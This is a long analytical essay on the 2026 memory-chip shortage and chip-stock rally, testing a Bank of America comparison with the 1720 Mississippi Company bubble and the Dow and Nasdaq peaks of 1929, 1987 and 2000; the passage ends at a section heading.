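Between 10 February 2025 and 14 May 2026, the price of DRAM memory chips rose 683% and that of NAND chips 793%, according to *Memory Chip Shortages Ripple Through Markets* (2026), a chart note from the Japanese bank MUFG. Most of the increase came after October 2025, when inventories of memory chips reached critical lows. From then until mid-May, the price of DRAM rose almost fivefold.

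The memory-chip shortage began after manufacturers made too many chips in 2022 and 2023, lost money on them and invested little in new factories. Demand from AI data centres then grew, and MUFG estimates that it will make up about 70% of all memory demand in 2026. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) control 95% of the DRAM market, and a new factory now takes three to five years to build, up from 18 to 24 months. Micron is spending $50 billion to expand in Boise, Idaho, but doesn't expect the new plants to produce chips until the end of 2028, according to *Memory and Storage Stocks Are on a Tear* (Singh, 2026).

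Customers therefore began to buy further ahead. Singh reports that all three companies had sold their entire HBM output through the end of 2026, and that Micron had signed a five-year agreement with one customer, whereas agreements in the industry used to last one year. Opening Bell Daily adds that Micron's customers were getting only about half of what they ordered.

Most of the money comes from the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. MUFG puts capital spending by the top five at $412 billion in 2025, $775 billion in 2026 and, on the higher analyst estimates, about $1 trillion in 2027. About a third of the 2026 total, some $260 billion, would go to memory, up from about 8% in 2023.

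On 18 March, Micron reported quarterly revenue of $23.86 billion and earnings of $12.20 a share, a record, according to Akros' *Catalyst Event* (2026). Its DRAM revenue had tripled in a year. Yet within the next two weeks, its shares had two of their worst days of the spring. Investors already knew about the shortage, the sold-out HBM and the record profits when they pushed the SOX to its March low, so these alone can't explain why the rally began on 31 March.

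Profit news helped sustain the rally. In late April, Intel reported much better results than investors expected, and its shares passed levels last seen in August 2000. Analysts raised their profit forecasts for the largest chip companies during the month. By 12 May, they expected earnings to grow 73% at Nvidia, 75% at AMD and 66% at Broadcom in the current financial year, according to Opening Bell Daily. The shortage had at first seemed to be mainly about memory chips, but these results suggested that AI spending was reaching most of the industry.

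### How prices soared while valuations fell

The forward price-earnings ratio, which compares a share's price with the profits analysts expect, falls when those profits rise faster than the price. The S&P 500 was up 10% for the year at the end of May, but Singh reports that its ratio had fallen from 22.0 to 21.1, so expected profits had risen by about 15%.

The same thing happened to chip stocks on a larger scale. In late April, the SOX was up by nearly half in four weeks, but its price-earnings ratio was still 30% below its late-2025 peak, according to StockCharts. At $747, Micron traded at about 13 times its expected earnings for 2026 and less than 8 times those for 2027. Analysts therefore expected its profits to grow by more than 60% in 2027, after a year that was already the best in its history.

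These ratios are uncertain because they depend on whose forecasts one uses and which months they cover. At the end of May, Singh put Micron at 10.2 times forward earnings and Nvidia at 21.4 times. Opening Bell Daily put them at 8.6 and 30.5 at around the same time, so its ratio for Nvidia was more than 40% higher.

Memory makers have a deeper problem, because their profits change much more than memory prices do. Suppose a company sells $100 worth of chips that cost $26 to make, which gives the 74% gross margin that Micron reported. Its gross profit is $74. If memory prices halve and it sells the same number of chips at the same cost, its revenue falls to $50 and its gross profit falls 68%, to $24. An investor who paid 10 times the old gross profit has now paid 31 times the new one. Earnings after overheads such as research would fall even more steeply.

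A halving of the price is not an extreme assumption, since DRAM would still cost almost four times as much as in February 2025. Long contracts might soften or delay the damage, depending on how firmly they fix prices. In the last downturn memory makers sold inventory at a loss, and a company with no profits has no meaningful price-earnings ratio.

### Who was buying

Ordinary investors joined the rally late. They largely stayed out in April, then in early May bought technology shares at the fastest weekly rate in a year, according to JPMorgan data in a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives. Their purchases of hardware shares were the second largest on record. Sandisk, Micron and Intel were among the favourites. By then the SOX had already risen about 60% in six weeks.

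In April, the chip-stock funds SOXX and SMH each had their largest monthly inflows ever, according to a second-hand report from Even Keel News, which cited Benzinga. This doesn't conflict with the JPMorgan figures, because both institutions and individuals can buy these funds. A newer fund of memory-chip stocks, with the ticker DRAM, reached $6.5 billion in 36 days, beating the previous record of 43 days set by BlackRock's bitcoin fund.

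Some professional investors may have had little choice but to buy. A fund manager measured against the world index fell 0.9 percentage points behind it in May just by not owning Micron and SK Hynix. Lamont worries about a squeeze, in which managers who own too few chip shares buy more to limit the risk of falling behind, which raises prices and puts pressure on other managers to buy. He draws on a 2013 study by Antti Petajisto, who argued that high dispersion makes some managers move their portfolios closer to the index. A squeeze would fit the pattern of late May, but Lamont raises it only as a concern and has no trading records to show that it happened.

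Hedge funds could have added to the buying by closing short positions. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, but can be forced to buy if the price rises. Roberts argued that the stocks that rose the most were those with large short positions, but he gave no figures. Few professionals seem to have been keen to open new short positions. Alexander Altmann, a strategist at Barclays, said shorting SMH struck him as "a career-limiting move".

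Options can push prices in the same direction. A dealer who sells a call option (the right to buy a share at a set price) usually buys some of the shares as protection and needs more of them as the price rises. It is unclear how much this happened in chip stocks. The options evidence that Lamont cites is about traders' expectations. In June the Cboe S&P 500 Dispersion Index, which is calculated from option prices, was close to a record high, which meant that traders were paying for protection against more months like May.

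Relief after the March sell-off best explains the start of the rally, because the index started rising on the day the news from Iran changed. Later buyers bought because the price had already gone up.

### Did profits justify the prices?

James DePorre, who traded through the dot-com bubble, made the case for the rally in *I Traded the Dot-Com Bubble and This AI Frenzy Is Different* (2026). The companies leading it had earnings, order books and customers who had committed themselves for years, unlike the internet start-ups of 1999. He also thought the mood was different. Buyers in 2000 couldn't imagine needing to sell, whereas those of 2026 were anxious and planned to get out at the first sign of trouble. DePorre expected any correction to come mostly through time and sideways trading. (A crowd of people who all plan to leave at the same moment does not sound especially safe, though.)

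Singh went further and suggested that memory might no longer be a boom-and-bust business, given the long contracts, the small number of producers and the growth of AI. If so, a multiple of about 10 was low.

Roberts thought that prices had risen faster than profits. He said they already reflected 2026 earnings, and that buyers in May were paying for growth in 2027 and 2028. He also argued that the companies with the worst fundamentals were leading the rally, since Micron had risen nearly 1,000% from its April 2025 low and AMD about 450%, compared with 140% for Nvidia. This second argument is weak, because Micron had a 74% gross margin and tripled DRAM revenue, so it was hardly the worst company in the sector, and much of its stock's rise followed its profits. His point about 2027 is much better, because Micron looked cheapest on forecasts for that year.

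Cameron Dawson, chief investment officer at NewEdge Wealth, took a position between the two. She thought this was the chip industry's largest and longest upswing ever, and said people had underestimated it since 2023. But she still thought the industry was cyclical and that weaker demand was "a question of when, not if".

Lamont was concerned about the forecasts themselves. Since 1985, analysts have predicted average earnings growth of 13% a year for the S&P 500, and companies have delivered about 7% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm*). By June 2026 the long-term forecast was 20.2%, above the 18.6% of 2000. Over five years, growth of 20.2% a year would multiply profits by 2.5, while 7% would multiply them by 1.4. These figures cover the whole American market, but chip companies had some of the highest growth forecasts in it.

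Micron's price suggests that investors didn't fully believe the forecasts. The stock traded at $970, or 10.2 times forward earnings, so analysts must have expected earnings of about $95 a share. If investors had thought earnings would stay that high, they would presumably have paid closer to the S&P 500's multiple of 21, or about $2,000 a share. At that multiple, a price of $970 corresponds to lasting earnings of about $46 a share, close to the $48.80 that Micron would earn in a year if every quarter matched its record of $12.20.

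So buyers at the end of May needed Micron's profits to settle at roughly the level of that record quarter, even without the further doubling that analysts expected. Micron had reached that level only during a shortage so severe that its customers were getting half the memory they ordered.

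## France in 1720 as a comparison

Coverage of Hartnett's table gives the French market of 1720 the widest gap, 73%. It is also the market least like a modern stock index, because that winter it consisted of one company, run by the same man who ran the bank that printed France's paper money.

### How John Law's system worked

In 1716 the French regent let John Law, a Scottish financier, open a bank in Paris that issued paper notes, payable in coin on demand. The crown took over the bank at the end of 1718, and after that the government decided how many notes to print.

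In 1717 Law also founded a company with a monopoly on trade with Louisiana, the French territory along the Mississippi. It issued 200,000 shares with a face value, or par, of 500 livres each. Buyers paid in government IOUs that traded well below face value, so a share cost far less than 500 livres in coin.

According to Condorelli's *Price momentum and the 1719-20 bubbles* (2018), the company bought France's Senegal Company in December 1718 and sent ten ships with soldiers and colonists to Louisiana. Around March 1719, Law advertised his confidence by buying options on a large number of shares at par. Between May and August, the company absorbed the French companies trading with Africa, the Indies and China, and took over the royal mints and the collection of most taxes.

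In August the company began to swap the national debt for shares. It would lend the king, at 3% interest, enough money to repay his creditors, and would raise that money by selling shares, largely to the same creditors. Creditors who bought shares thus owned part of a company whose largest asset was a loan to the government.

Five share issues between June and September raised the company's nominal capital from 100 million livres to 300 million, divided into 600,000 shares. The company offered half of these shares in the last three issues at 5,000 livres each, ten times par, to raise 1.5 billion livres.

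Buyers could get a 5,000-livre share by paying 500 livres at once and the rest in instalments of 500. If the share price then doubled to 10,000, the part-paid share was worth 10,000 minus the 4,500 still owed, or 5,500 livres. The buyer had gained 5,000 livres, ten times the first payment. The bank also lent notes against shares at about 2% interest, so shareholders could borrow to pay the next instalment or buy more shares.

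By the end of 1719 the company was supporting its own share price. It merged with the bank in February 1720, and in March it fixed the price at 9,000 livres and promised to exchange shares for notes at that price. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, dates the bursting of the bubble to this promise, because it committed the government to printing money to prop up the shares. Buying back all 600,000 shares would have taken 5.4 billion livres in new notes. The quantity of notes roughly doubled that spring.

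Law tried to reverse course with a decree of 21 May, which would have lowered the share price in steps to 5,000 livres and halved the value of the notes. The public was furious, and the government withdrew the decree on 25 May. Two days later the regent put Law under house arrest. By Condorelli's figures, the shares fell 17% between 20 and 27 May and another 45% in the next four days, a total of 54% in under two weeks. They recovered briefly when Law returned to office on 1 June, then declined for months, reaching their low on 23 December, the day after he fled France.

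The PWS article attributes the collapse to a few investors who tried to exchange their paper for gold. Withdrawals of coin did strain the bank early in 1720, and Law responded by restricting how much coin people could hold. But the share price had official support at the time, and it collapsed in May because of the decree.

### What the shares cost, and when they peaked

Most popular accounts have the shares going from 500 livres in January 1719 to 10,000 in December. The dated prices are a little different:

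| Date | Price in livres | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 | 315 | Global Financial Data's *An Index for the First Two Centuries of Stock Markets* |
| 3 January 1719 | 475 | Global Financial Data (2019) |
| 3 March 1719 | 440 (12% below par) | Condorelli |
| 18 November 1719 | 9,000 (quoted as 1,800, evidently a percentage of par) | A London newspaper, quoted by Condorelli |
| 21 November 1719 | 10,000 | Global Financial Data |

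The starting price of 500 is nearly right, but the shares were still below par in March and began their big rise only in May. Condorelli dates the peak to 25 December 1719, so the "1720 peak" in retellings of Hartnett's note is slightly late. That difference matters a good deal for the 73% figure.

The sources agree less well on the size of the rise and fall. A rise from 315 to 10,000 livres is a gain of about 3,100%, and Condorelli's price index peaks at 36.5, apparently with the first price of August 1718 set to 1. Taylor (2019), in *Investors and the French Revolution*, puts the gain at over 4,000% and the subsequent loss at 99%. PWS reports a fall from 10,000 to 1,000 livres, a loss of 90%. The gap between the two loss figures may be partly due to the currency, since 1,000 livres in Law's notes bought far less coin at the end of 1720 than a year earlier.

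### Where the 73% comes from

One account of Hartnett's table calls the French series the "CAC All-Tradable" index, a modern Paris index that nobody calculated in 1720. But Global Financial Data, a Californian company, sells long price histories made by joining modern indexes to older records. Its *GFD Finaeon Series Guide* (2024) lists a "France CAC All-Tradable Index (w/GFD extension)" that starts in 1718, while the index without the extension starts in 1990. Bank of America hasn't named its supplier in any coverage of the note, but the match in name and dates is unlikely to be a coincidence.

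Bryan Taylor, the company's chief economist, explains in *Five Financial Eras* (2026) that the French series follows the Compagnie des Indes (the Mississippi Company's later name) in the 1700s and the Banque de France from 1801 to 1841. After that it uses railway and other shares that traded in Paris and London, and from 1900 it uses official indexes.

The 73% is therefore almost certainly the gap between one company's share price and its average. "French market" is still a fair label in one sense because, according to Condorelli, this was the only stock that traded in Paris between September 1719 and May 1720.

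It is less clear how often the series records a price. Global Financial Data ends its codes for monthly series with an M and for daily ones with a D. The French code ends in D, but a series that is daily now can have less frequent prices for the 1700s. The company took its eighteenth-century Paris prices from a newspaper that began printing them in 1745, so it must have found those for 1719 and 1720 elsewhere. Its world index, described in *GFD World Index 2.0*, uses month-end values, and a 200-day average calculated from those could differ considerably from one calculated from daily prices.

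### Recalculating the gap

Condorelli's figures allow a rough check. His index stood at 18.2 on 22 September 1719, after a gain of 785% since 17 June, so the June level must have been about 2.06. The index then doubled to 36.5 by 25 December. Three points are few for estimating a 200-day average, but the price rose so much that they still narrow the estimate.

The prices between those dates have to be interpolated, either with straight lines or by assuming constant percentage growth. Constant growth keeps prices lower for longer, so it gives a lower average and a wider gap. The number of calendar days to average over is also a choice. A modern 200-day average spans about 280 calendar days, because exchanges close at weekends. Paris seems to have traded on Saturdays too, which would shorten the span, and a 200-day average of a series with its missing days filled in could cover as few as 200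 calendar days.

In the table, the lower figure in each pair assumes that prices moved in straight lines between known values, and the higher figure assumes constant growth between them. Both use the 17 June price for all earlier dates. The last two rows assume that the price stayed at its peak into 1720, which is generous because the official price in March was 9,000 livres.

| Date | Index | Gap over 200 calendar days | Gap over 280 calendar days |
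|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 1719 | 18.2 | 205–291% | 275–366% |
| 25 December 1719 | 36.5 | 104–128% | 174–203% |
| 31 January 1720 | 36.5 | 53–64% | 104–120% |
| 29 February 1720 | 36.5 | 31–36% | 70–81% |

The December estimates are all above 100%, far higher than 73%. A reading of 73% fits a date between mid-January and early March 1720, when the price had levelled off and the average was still rising towards it. Hartnett's team may have measured the gap at a peak that falls in 1720 in its data, or its prices may be sparser than Condorelli's. Either way, 73% is probably too low for the shares' actual peak.

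The September row weakens the comparison more. The gap was far wider then than at Christmas, yet the price went on to double. Anyone who sold at a 73% gap on the way up would have left the market by the summer of 1719, many months before the collapse. Hartnett's table gives the gap at the peak, but nobody could have known in advance when the peak would come.

### Adjusting for the livre

A share price in livres can rise simply because the livre is losing value. To remove that effect, let v be the livre's value on the day of the reading, divided by its average value over the preceding 200 days:

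adjusted gap = (1 + gap) × v − 1

If the livre was worth 6.4% less than its recent average, France's 73% falls to 62%, the same as the SOX. If it was worth 10.4% less, the figure falls to 55%, the same as the Nasdaq, and if it was worth 20% less, to 38%.

Prices in Paris rose quickly in the winter of 1719–20 as the notes multiplied, so a loss of more than 6% is very likely for a reading taken in early 1720. That would put the SOX ahead of France. American inflation of about 4% a year takes only two or three points off the SOX reading.

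The estimates for December are more robust. Even if the livre had lost 20% by then, the lowest would fall from 104% to about 64%, roughly level with the SOX, and the highest would still be over 140%. Whether France or the SOX ranks higher depends at least as much on the date and the currency as on how wild the two markets were.

### The momentum study

Condorelli wanted to compare bubbles from different centuries without having to decide what the shares were really worth. He used the relative strength index, or RSI, a gauge that traders have used since 1978 to measure how steadily a price is rising:

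RS = average daily gain / average daily loss

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + RS)

Both averages start with 14 days of prices, and each later day counts for one fourteenth of the new average. Equal gains and losses give an RSI of 50. If the average gain is three times the average loss, the RSI is 75. Traders call anything above 70 overbought.

The Dow Jones index spent about 10% of its days at or above 70 between 1896 and the start of 2018. It stayed there for 15 or more days in a row only 42 times, and its longest streak was 34 trading days, in 1915. Mississippi shares stayed above 70 for 98 days, from 17 June to 22 September 1719. Condorelli counted calendar days, but even on a five-day trading week that would be about twice the Dow's record. After a month's pause, the shares stayed above 70 for another 48 days.

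Momentum then faded while the price was still rising. The RSI peaked at 95.2 on 12 September and had fallen to 65.9, which isn't overbought, by the time the price peaked on 25 December. The gap in the recalculation above followed the same pattern, largely because both measures respond to the recent pace of gains, and percentage gains were largest in the summer.

Condorelli also added up the overbought readings over each boom. The Mississippi Company scored 1,432, compared with 1,425 for the Nasdaq between 1994 and 2000 and 1,586 for the Dow between 1923 and 1929. He describes the total as a sum of RSI readings, but it must be a sum of the points above 70, because 98 days at 70 would alone come to 6,860.

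Three such similar scores are weak evidence for a law of bubbles. The French boom took little more than a year and the American ones about six, so a short frenzy and a long, steady rise can end up with the same score. The highest score in the study, 2,042, belongs to London's Million Bank, which was in effect a fund of government securities and rose much less than the shares of the South Sea Company, the centre of London's bubble that year. The American bull market that began in 2009 had also reached the range of the famous bubbles by January 2018, without having crashed. Condorelli writes that he isn't sure how to interpret some of these results and that the study is meant to compare markets, not forecast them, though he does suggest that the American score left that bull market some room to rise.

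His archival letters may be more useful. In early November 1719, the Duke of Chandos wrote to his agent in France that he feared a "sudden downfall" in Mississippi shares, though not soon, and did not plan to hold them to the end. James DePorre described a very similar mood among chip investors in 2026 and took it as a sign that this time was different, but there were evidently nervous buyers who planned to sell early in 1719 too.

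### How good the match is

Both prices rose very fast, but Mississippi shares rose much faster. At their average pace between June and September 1719, they would have gained about 175% in 45 days. The SOX gained 69% in the 45 days before Hartnett's note.

In both booms, investors were also excited about a new market. Goetzmann and his co-authors found that the booms of 1720, which they studied mainly in London and Amsterdam, had some basis in the prospects for Atlantic trade, new kinds of marine insurance and the publicly traded company itself. Investors paid too much, but these developments did turn out to be important. People who think both that AI will change the economy and that chip stocks are too expensive can cite 1720 in support.

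The comparison between a company and an index is weaker because single stocks swing more than indexes do. A single chip stock is a better match for Mississippi shares. Micron was about 160% above its 200-day average in June 2026, which is within the range of the December 1719 estimates and more than double the 73%. The rally did therefore produce a gap as large as the French one, but in one company. Getting anywhere near 73% is also more remarkable for the SOX, which has 30 members, than the raw comparison makes it look.

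The French company's business had little in common with the chipmakers'. It received 3% interest on about 1.5 billion livres of the king's debt, or roughly 75 livres a share. That was a return of 0.75% at a share price of 10,000 livres. The rest of its income had to come from taxes, the mint and colonies that had barely begun to produce anything. It promised a dividend of 200 livres for 1720, or 2% of the share price. Micron traded at about ten times its expected profits, so it would earn roughly 10% of its share price in a year if the forecasts were right. Chip companies were already making profits, though investors could be badly wrong about how long the memory shortage would last.

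The decisive difference from the 2026 rally is that Law's company could print the money people used to buy its shares. It could also lend them that money against the shares and buy the shares back with more of it. While that lasted, the share price depended mainly on how much money Law was willing to issue. This is also why the shares and the currency collapsed together. A chipmaker can buy back its own stock, but it has to earn or borrow the dollars first.

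### Suppliers who finance their customers

Someone could still reasonably see a parallel, because a company can create demand for its own products without printing money, by funding its customers. Slope of Hope's *Headline News* (2026), a post on a trading blog, complained in May of "circular relationships" among the companies building AI data centres. Its example, Nvidia's support for the glass and fibre maker Corning, is a poor one because Corning sells parts for data centres and isn't an important buyer of chips.

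AMD's agreement with OpenAI is a much better example. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed AMD's processors and AMD's share price reached certain levels. At the price of $503.62 on 26 May 2026, all 160 million shares would have been worth about $80 billion. A higher AMD share price therefore gives OpenAI more to spend on chips, its orders raise AMD's expected profits, and the higher expected profits raise the share price again. AMD is paying for demand with its own shares, an idea similar to Law's.

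Share valuations can amplify such a loop. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a customer, which spends it all on chips that cost $300 million to make. The chipmaker reports $700 million of gross profit. If investors value that profit at 20 times, they add $14 billion to the chipmaker's market value because of an order it funded itself. The chipmaker also owns a stake in the customer. The arrangement is sound if the customer prospers, but if the customer fails, the stake becomes worthless and the orders stop at the same time.

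Suppliers probably funded only a small share of chip orders in spring 2026, so this loop probably explains little of the rally. The five largest cloud companies planned $775 billion of capital spending for the year and were paying for it mostly from their own profits and borrowing. The memory makers leading the rally had more orders than they could fill and did not need to finance anyone. The loop also has no equivalent of Law's power to issue notes to hold his shares at 9,000 livres when they weakened, which postponed their fall but then brought down the currency too. If AMD's shares fell, OpenAI's rights would lose value immediately, and chip orders would suffer without a Law-style peg to delay the effect.

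## The Dow in 1929 and 1987 and the Nasdaq in 2000

Hartnett's sentence about chips does not mention the crashes of 1929 or 1987, though both come up in almost any discussion of market peaks. The Dow Jones Industrial Average is easier to compare with the SOX than John Law's company is, because it already had 30 members in both years. But the Dow stood only about a fifth above its 200-day average at each peak. Of the three best-known American peaks, only the Nasdaq's in 2000 was anywhere near 62% above the 200-day average.

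### The three peaks in numbers

| | Dow, 1929 | Dow, 1987 | Nasdaq Composite, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of peak | 3 September | 25 August | 10 March |
| Closing level | 381.17 | 2,722.42 | 5,048.62 |
| 200-day average | about 323 | about 2,240 | about 3,260 |
| Gap | about 18% | about 22% | 55% |
| Gain over the previous year | about 58% | about 45% | about 110% |
| Drawdown | 89% by July 1932 | 36% by October 1987 | 78% by October 2002 |
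| Time from peak to recovery | 25 years | 2 years | 15 years |

The 55% gap for the Nasdaq is Hartnett's figure, and the Nasdaq's average is calculated from it. No coverage of his note gives a gap for the Dow, so both Dow averages are estimates, made by joining month-end closes with straight lines instead of using all 200 daily closes. The Dow gaps could be off by a percentage point or two.

The 1929 estimate can't be badly wrong. The New York Stock Exchange opened on Saturdays then, so the 200 trading days before the peak went back only to the first week of January, and the Dow's lowest close in that time was about 293. Its 200-day average couldn't have been lower than that, so the Dow was at most about 30% above the average at its peak, less than half the SOX's gap.

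Some published figures for these crashes differ from those in the table. *10 Biggest US Stock Market Bubbles Ranked* (2026) gives the 1987 drawdown as 23%, but that was the fall on 19 October alone. It also measures the 1.8-year recovery from the crash instead of the August peak. Veneroso and Pasquali (2021), in *The Souk Al-Manakh*, give the Nasdaq's loss as 82% in their text and 78% in their table of bubbles. The index's closing price fell from 5,048.62 at the top to 1,114.11 at the bottom, a loss of 78%.

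The Nasdaq's 110% gain is typical of a bubble's last year. Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, studied about 100 bubbles since the Second World War and found that prices roughly doubled in the 12 months before the peak. The Dow's run-ups to its 1929 and 1987 peaks were smaller.

### How long the Nasdaq stayed above 50%

The same month-end method gives a gap of 56% for the Nasdaq on 10 March 2000, so Hartnett's 55% holds up. A related claim does not. *Semiconductor Stocks Trade Like 1720s Mississippi Bubble*, the PWS article, reports that the Nasdaq held more than 50% above its average "for several months" before it broke. These are the gaps around the peak, estimated from month-end closes except for Hartnett's own figure:

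| Date | Nasdaq close | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1999 | 4,069 | 45% |
| 31 January 2000 | 3,940 | 33% |
| 29 February 2000 | 4,697 | 49% |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | 55% |
| 7 April 2000 | 4,446 | 28% |
| 14 April 2000 | 3,321 | −5% |

The index spent about two weeks above 50%, all in the first half of March. It had come close in early January, then dropped back as the price slipped and the average kept rising.

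The PWS writer cited the "several months" to argue that a wide gap can last a long time before anything happens. The actual record makes the gap look like a better timing signal, since anyone who sold when it passed 50% got out within days of the top. But nobody in 1999 had a reason to prefer 50% to 45%, and someone with a 45% limit would have sold at the end of December and missed a further 24% gain.

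### 1929: borrowed money

In the 1920s, Americans could buy shares by putting down a deposit and borrowing the rest from a broker, with the shares as security. Loans to brokers roughly doubled in less than two years and reached about $8.5 billion by October 1929.

Suppose an investor puts down $25 and borrows $75 to buy $100 of shares, and the price falls 10%. The shares are now worth $90 and the loan is still $75, so the investor's stake is $15, a sixth of the holding. If the broker requires a stake of at least a quarter, the investor must either add $7.50 in cash or sell $30 of shares to repay part of the loan. A 10% fall in the price can thus force the sale of a third of the holding. Those sales lower the price again, and other borrowers then have to add cash or sell too.

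Credit also became more expensive in August, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised its main lending rate from 5% to 6%. By 23 October the Dow had fallen about 20% from its peak, enough to use up many deposits. It lost 12.8% on Monday 28 October and another 11.7% the next day. By mid-November it was down 48% from its peak, and by the end of the year brokers' loans had fallen by more than half.

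Margin loans explain those ten weeks much better than they explain the 89% fall, because most of what people remember as the crash of 1929 was part of the Great Depression. The Dow recovered about half of its loss by April 1930, then fell for two more years as banks failed and profits collapsed. *Three Graphs of the Dow Jones Industrial Average* records a low of 41.22 on 8 July 1932.

Share prices in 1929 weren't especially high relative to profits. Veneroso and Pasquali put the market at 20 times earnings that year, a level it reached about nine times between 1890 and 1993, usually at the end of an ordinary bull market. They don't count 1929 as a true bubble.

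### 1987: rising yields and automatic selling

The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 7% at the start of 1987 to about 10% in mid-October. Stocks rose anyway until late August. In the week of 12 October, poor trade figures pushed yields up again, and the Dow lost more than 10% in three days.

Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, which was a trading formula rather than an insurance policy. Under the formula, they sold stock-index futures (contracts whose value moves with an index) as the market fell, so that they had less and less at risk. This works well for one fund, but if many funds do it, they all need buyers at the same moment.

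The Brady commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the crash, calculated how much portfolio insurers still had to sell as of that weekend. They managed at least $60 billion of shares, and a typical formula required them to sell 20%, or $12 billion, after a 10% fall. By Friday evening they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday 19 October they tried to catch up. Their orders pushed futures well below the value of the underlying shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York. The Dow dropped 22.6% that day, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

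Today, a fund that promises three times the daily return of a chip index must sell after every fall to keep its exposure at three times its assets. With $10 billion of assets, it holds $30 billion of exposure. If the index falls 10%, its assets shrink to $7 billion and its exposure to $27 billion. Three times its assets is now only $21 billion, so it has to sell $6 billion before the close. This selling is as mechanical as it was in 1987, but it happens every day instead of building up a backlog.

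One point in Hartnett's note also loosely fits 1987, though he doesn't mention that year. He and his colleagues pointed out that bond yields have tended to rise by about half a percentage point in the three months after a new Federal Reserve chair takes over. Alan Greenspan became chair on 11 August 1987, two weeks before the Dow's peak, and Kevin Warsh was new to the job in the spring of 2026. They instead compared the rise in yields with 1999 and 2009, when yields and the Nasdaq also climbed together. Because 1999 came just before a crash and 2009 began a long bull market, they wrote that prices resembled either the start of a cycle or the end of one.

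### 2000: companies that needed a high share price

In the Nasdaq of 2000, many of the companies themselves were weak. Veneroso and Pasquali describe hundreds of stocks with little or no earnings, which investors valued by counting page views and clicks. A business that loses money has to keep raising more, usually by selling shares, which is easy while the price is high. On 20 March 2000, ten days after the peak, the magazine *Barron's* published a survey of 207 internet companies and warned that at least 51 of them would run out of cash within a year. Lower share prices hurt such companies directly by cutting off the funding they needed to keep operating.

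The supply of shares was growing too. Nearly 500 companies went public in the United States in 1999, and their shares rose about 70% on average on the first day. (Cerebras, the chip start-up that listed on the day of Hartnett's note, rose 68%.) A young company typically sold only a small part of its stock, and its founders and early backers had to wait about six months before selling theirs. While they waited, a few enthusiastic buyers could set the price for the whole company. If 10% of the shares were trading and the rest became free to sell, the number available rose tenfold. The economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson later argued that this newly saleable stock helped to end the boom because people who doubted the prices finally had shares to sell.

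The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000. Higher rates hurt companies whose profits lay far in the future more than companies that were already profitable.

The PWS article attributes the Nasdaq's fall to a headline about Japan slipping into recession. This roughly fits the timing of the first drop, on 13 March, but by 24 March the index was back within 2% of its peak. The crash came in the week of 10 April, when the index lost 25%. It fell nearly 10% on the Friday, after an unexpectedly high inflation figure made further interest-rate rises seem likely.

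Profits were a warning sign for years before the Nasdaq peaked in 2000. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, notes that American corporate profits peaked as a share of the economy in early 1997 and fell until 2000. The extra interest that companies with weak credit paid, compared with the government, also rose steadily from late 1997. In 2026, by contrast, profits were still growing and that extra interest was close to its lowest ever.

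One of Hartnett's symptoms, "collapsing vol", may describe a few calm weeks in May 2026, but it doesn't match CME's account of the run-up to the 2000 crash that he compared them with. The volatility that option prices implied for the S&P 500 began to rise in late 1996 and was still making higher highs as the 2000 peak approached.

### Why the Dow cases don't support the warning

The Dow crashed in 1929 and 1987 without first reaching a gap of 50% or 60%. Its gaps at those peaks were below even the average for past bubbles in Hartnett's work, whether that average is taken as 29% or 35%. A crash therefore doesn't require a wide gap, so investors can't treat a narrow one as a sign of safety.

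The crashes of 1929 and 1987 show that stock markets sometimes fall very quickly, but that risk exists in any year. Both crashes began with gaps of about 20%, so they can't be used to estimate how often a gap of 62% leads to a crash. The SOX also wasn't on the Dow's path by this measure, because its gap was about three times as large.

In both 1929 and 1987, the Dow was already below its 200-day average before its worst single-day falls. It was about 9% below on Saturday 26 October 1929, before the two huge falls, and about 5% below on Friday 16 October 1987. Both figures again use month-end prices. In 2000, however, the Nasdaq was still 28% above its average when the April collapse began.

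The width of the gap was also a poor guide to how far prices fell afterwards. A return to the 200-day average would have taken 15% off the Dow in 1929, 18% off the Dow in 1987 and 35% off the Nasdaq in 2000. In roughly the first two months after each peak, the losses were 48%, 36% and 37%. The narrowest gap came before the largest fall, both over two months and over the full decline. Three cases are too few to draw conclusions from that order, but they do rule out the idea that the gap determines the size of the loss.

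### Was a 20% gap just as unusual for the Dow?

A defender of the comparison could reply that the Dow is less volatile than the SOX, so a 20% gap may have been as extreme for the Dow as 62% was for chip stocks. The two indexes have the same number of members, but the 1929 Dow mixed steel, car, oil, tobacco and retail companies. It also included the Radio Corporation of America, the decade's favourite technology stock, which rose from 85 to 420 in 1928. The Dow's gap largely hides gains like RCA's, whereas the SOX consists entirely of companies in the favoured industry.

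Allianz Trade's study supports part of this reply. It measures how fast investors feel a market is rising, using an average of past returns that gives more weight to recent days as a rise speeds up. A market counts as a bubble if this "perceived return" is above 15% a year at a lasting peak. The S&P 500's reading was only 12.56% on 3 September 1929 and 12.48% on 25 August 1987, so the test missed both crashes. The study also found that narrower markets reach higher readings. In March 2000 biotechnology stocks had a higher reading than the Nasdaq, which had a higher one than the S&P 500. The index of world stocks reached only 13.2%, not far above the S&P 500's readings in 1929 and 1987. Using one threshold for 44 markets therefore has the same weakness as comparing raw gaps.

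A more direct test is to divide each gap by the index's usual annual volatility, the rough correction used earlier. If the Dow's usual volatility was about 18%, like the modern S&P 500's, its adjusted gaps were 1.0 in 1929 and 1.2 in 1987, compared with 1.85 for the SOX in May 2026. To match the SOX, the Dow's usual volatility would need to have been below 10% in 1929 or 12% in 1987, but it was higher in both periods. The reply is therefore half right, since the raw SOX gap was about three times the Dow's and the correction removes more than half of the difference, but not all of it.

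Accepting the reply, though, makes the gap less reliable as a warning. After the correction, the SOX reading for March 2024 is 1.08, between the readings at the Dow's two peaks, yet chip investors went on to make large gains for more than two years. Anyone who treats the Dow's readings as warnings would have to count March 2024 as an equally strong false alarm.

Condorelli's running total of overbought readings would rank 1929 higher, but it favours long rises like the Dow's over short ones like the SOX's.

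### Profits and valuations in 2000 and 2026

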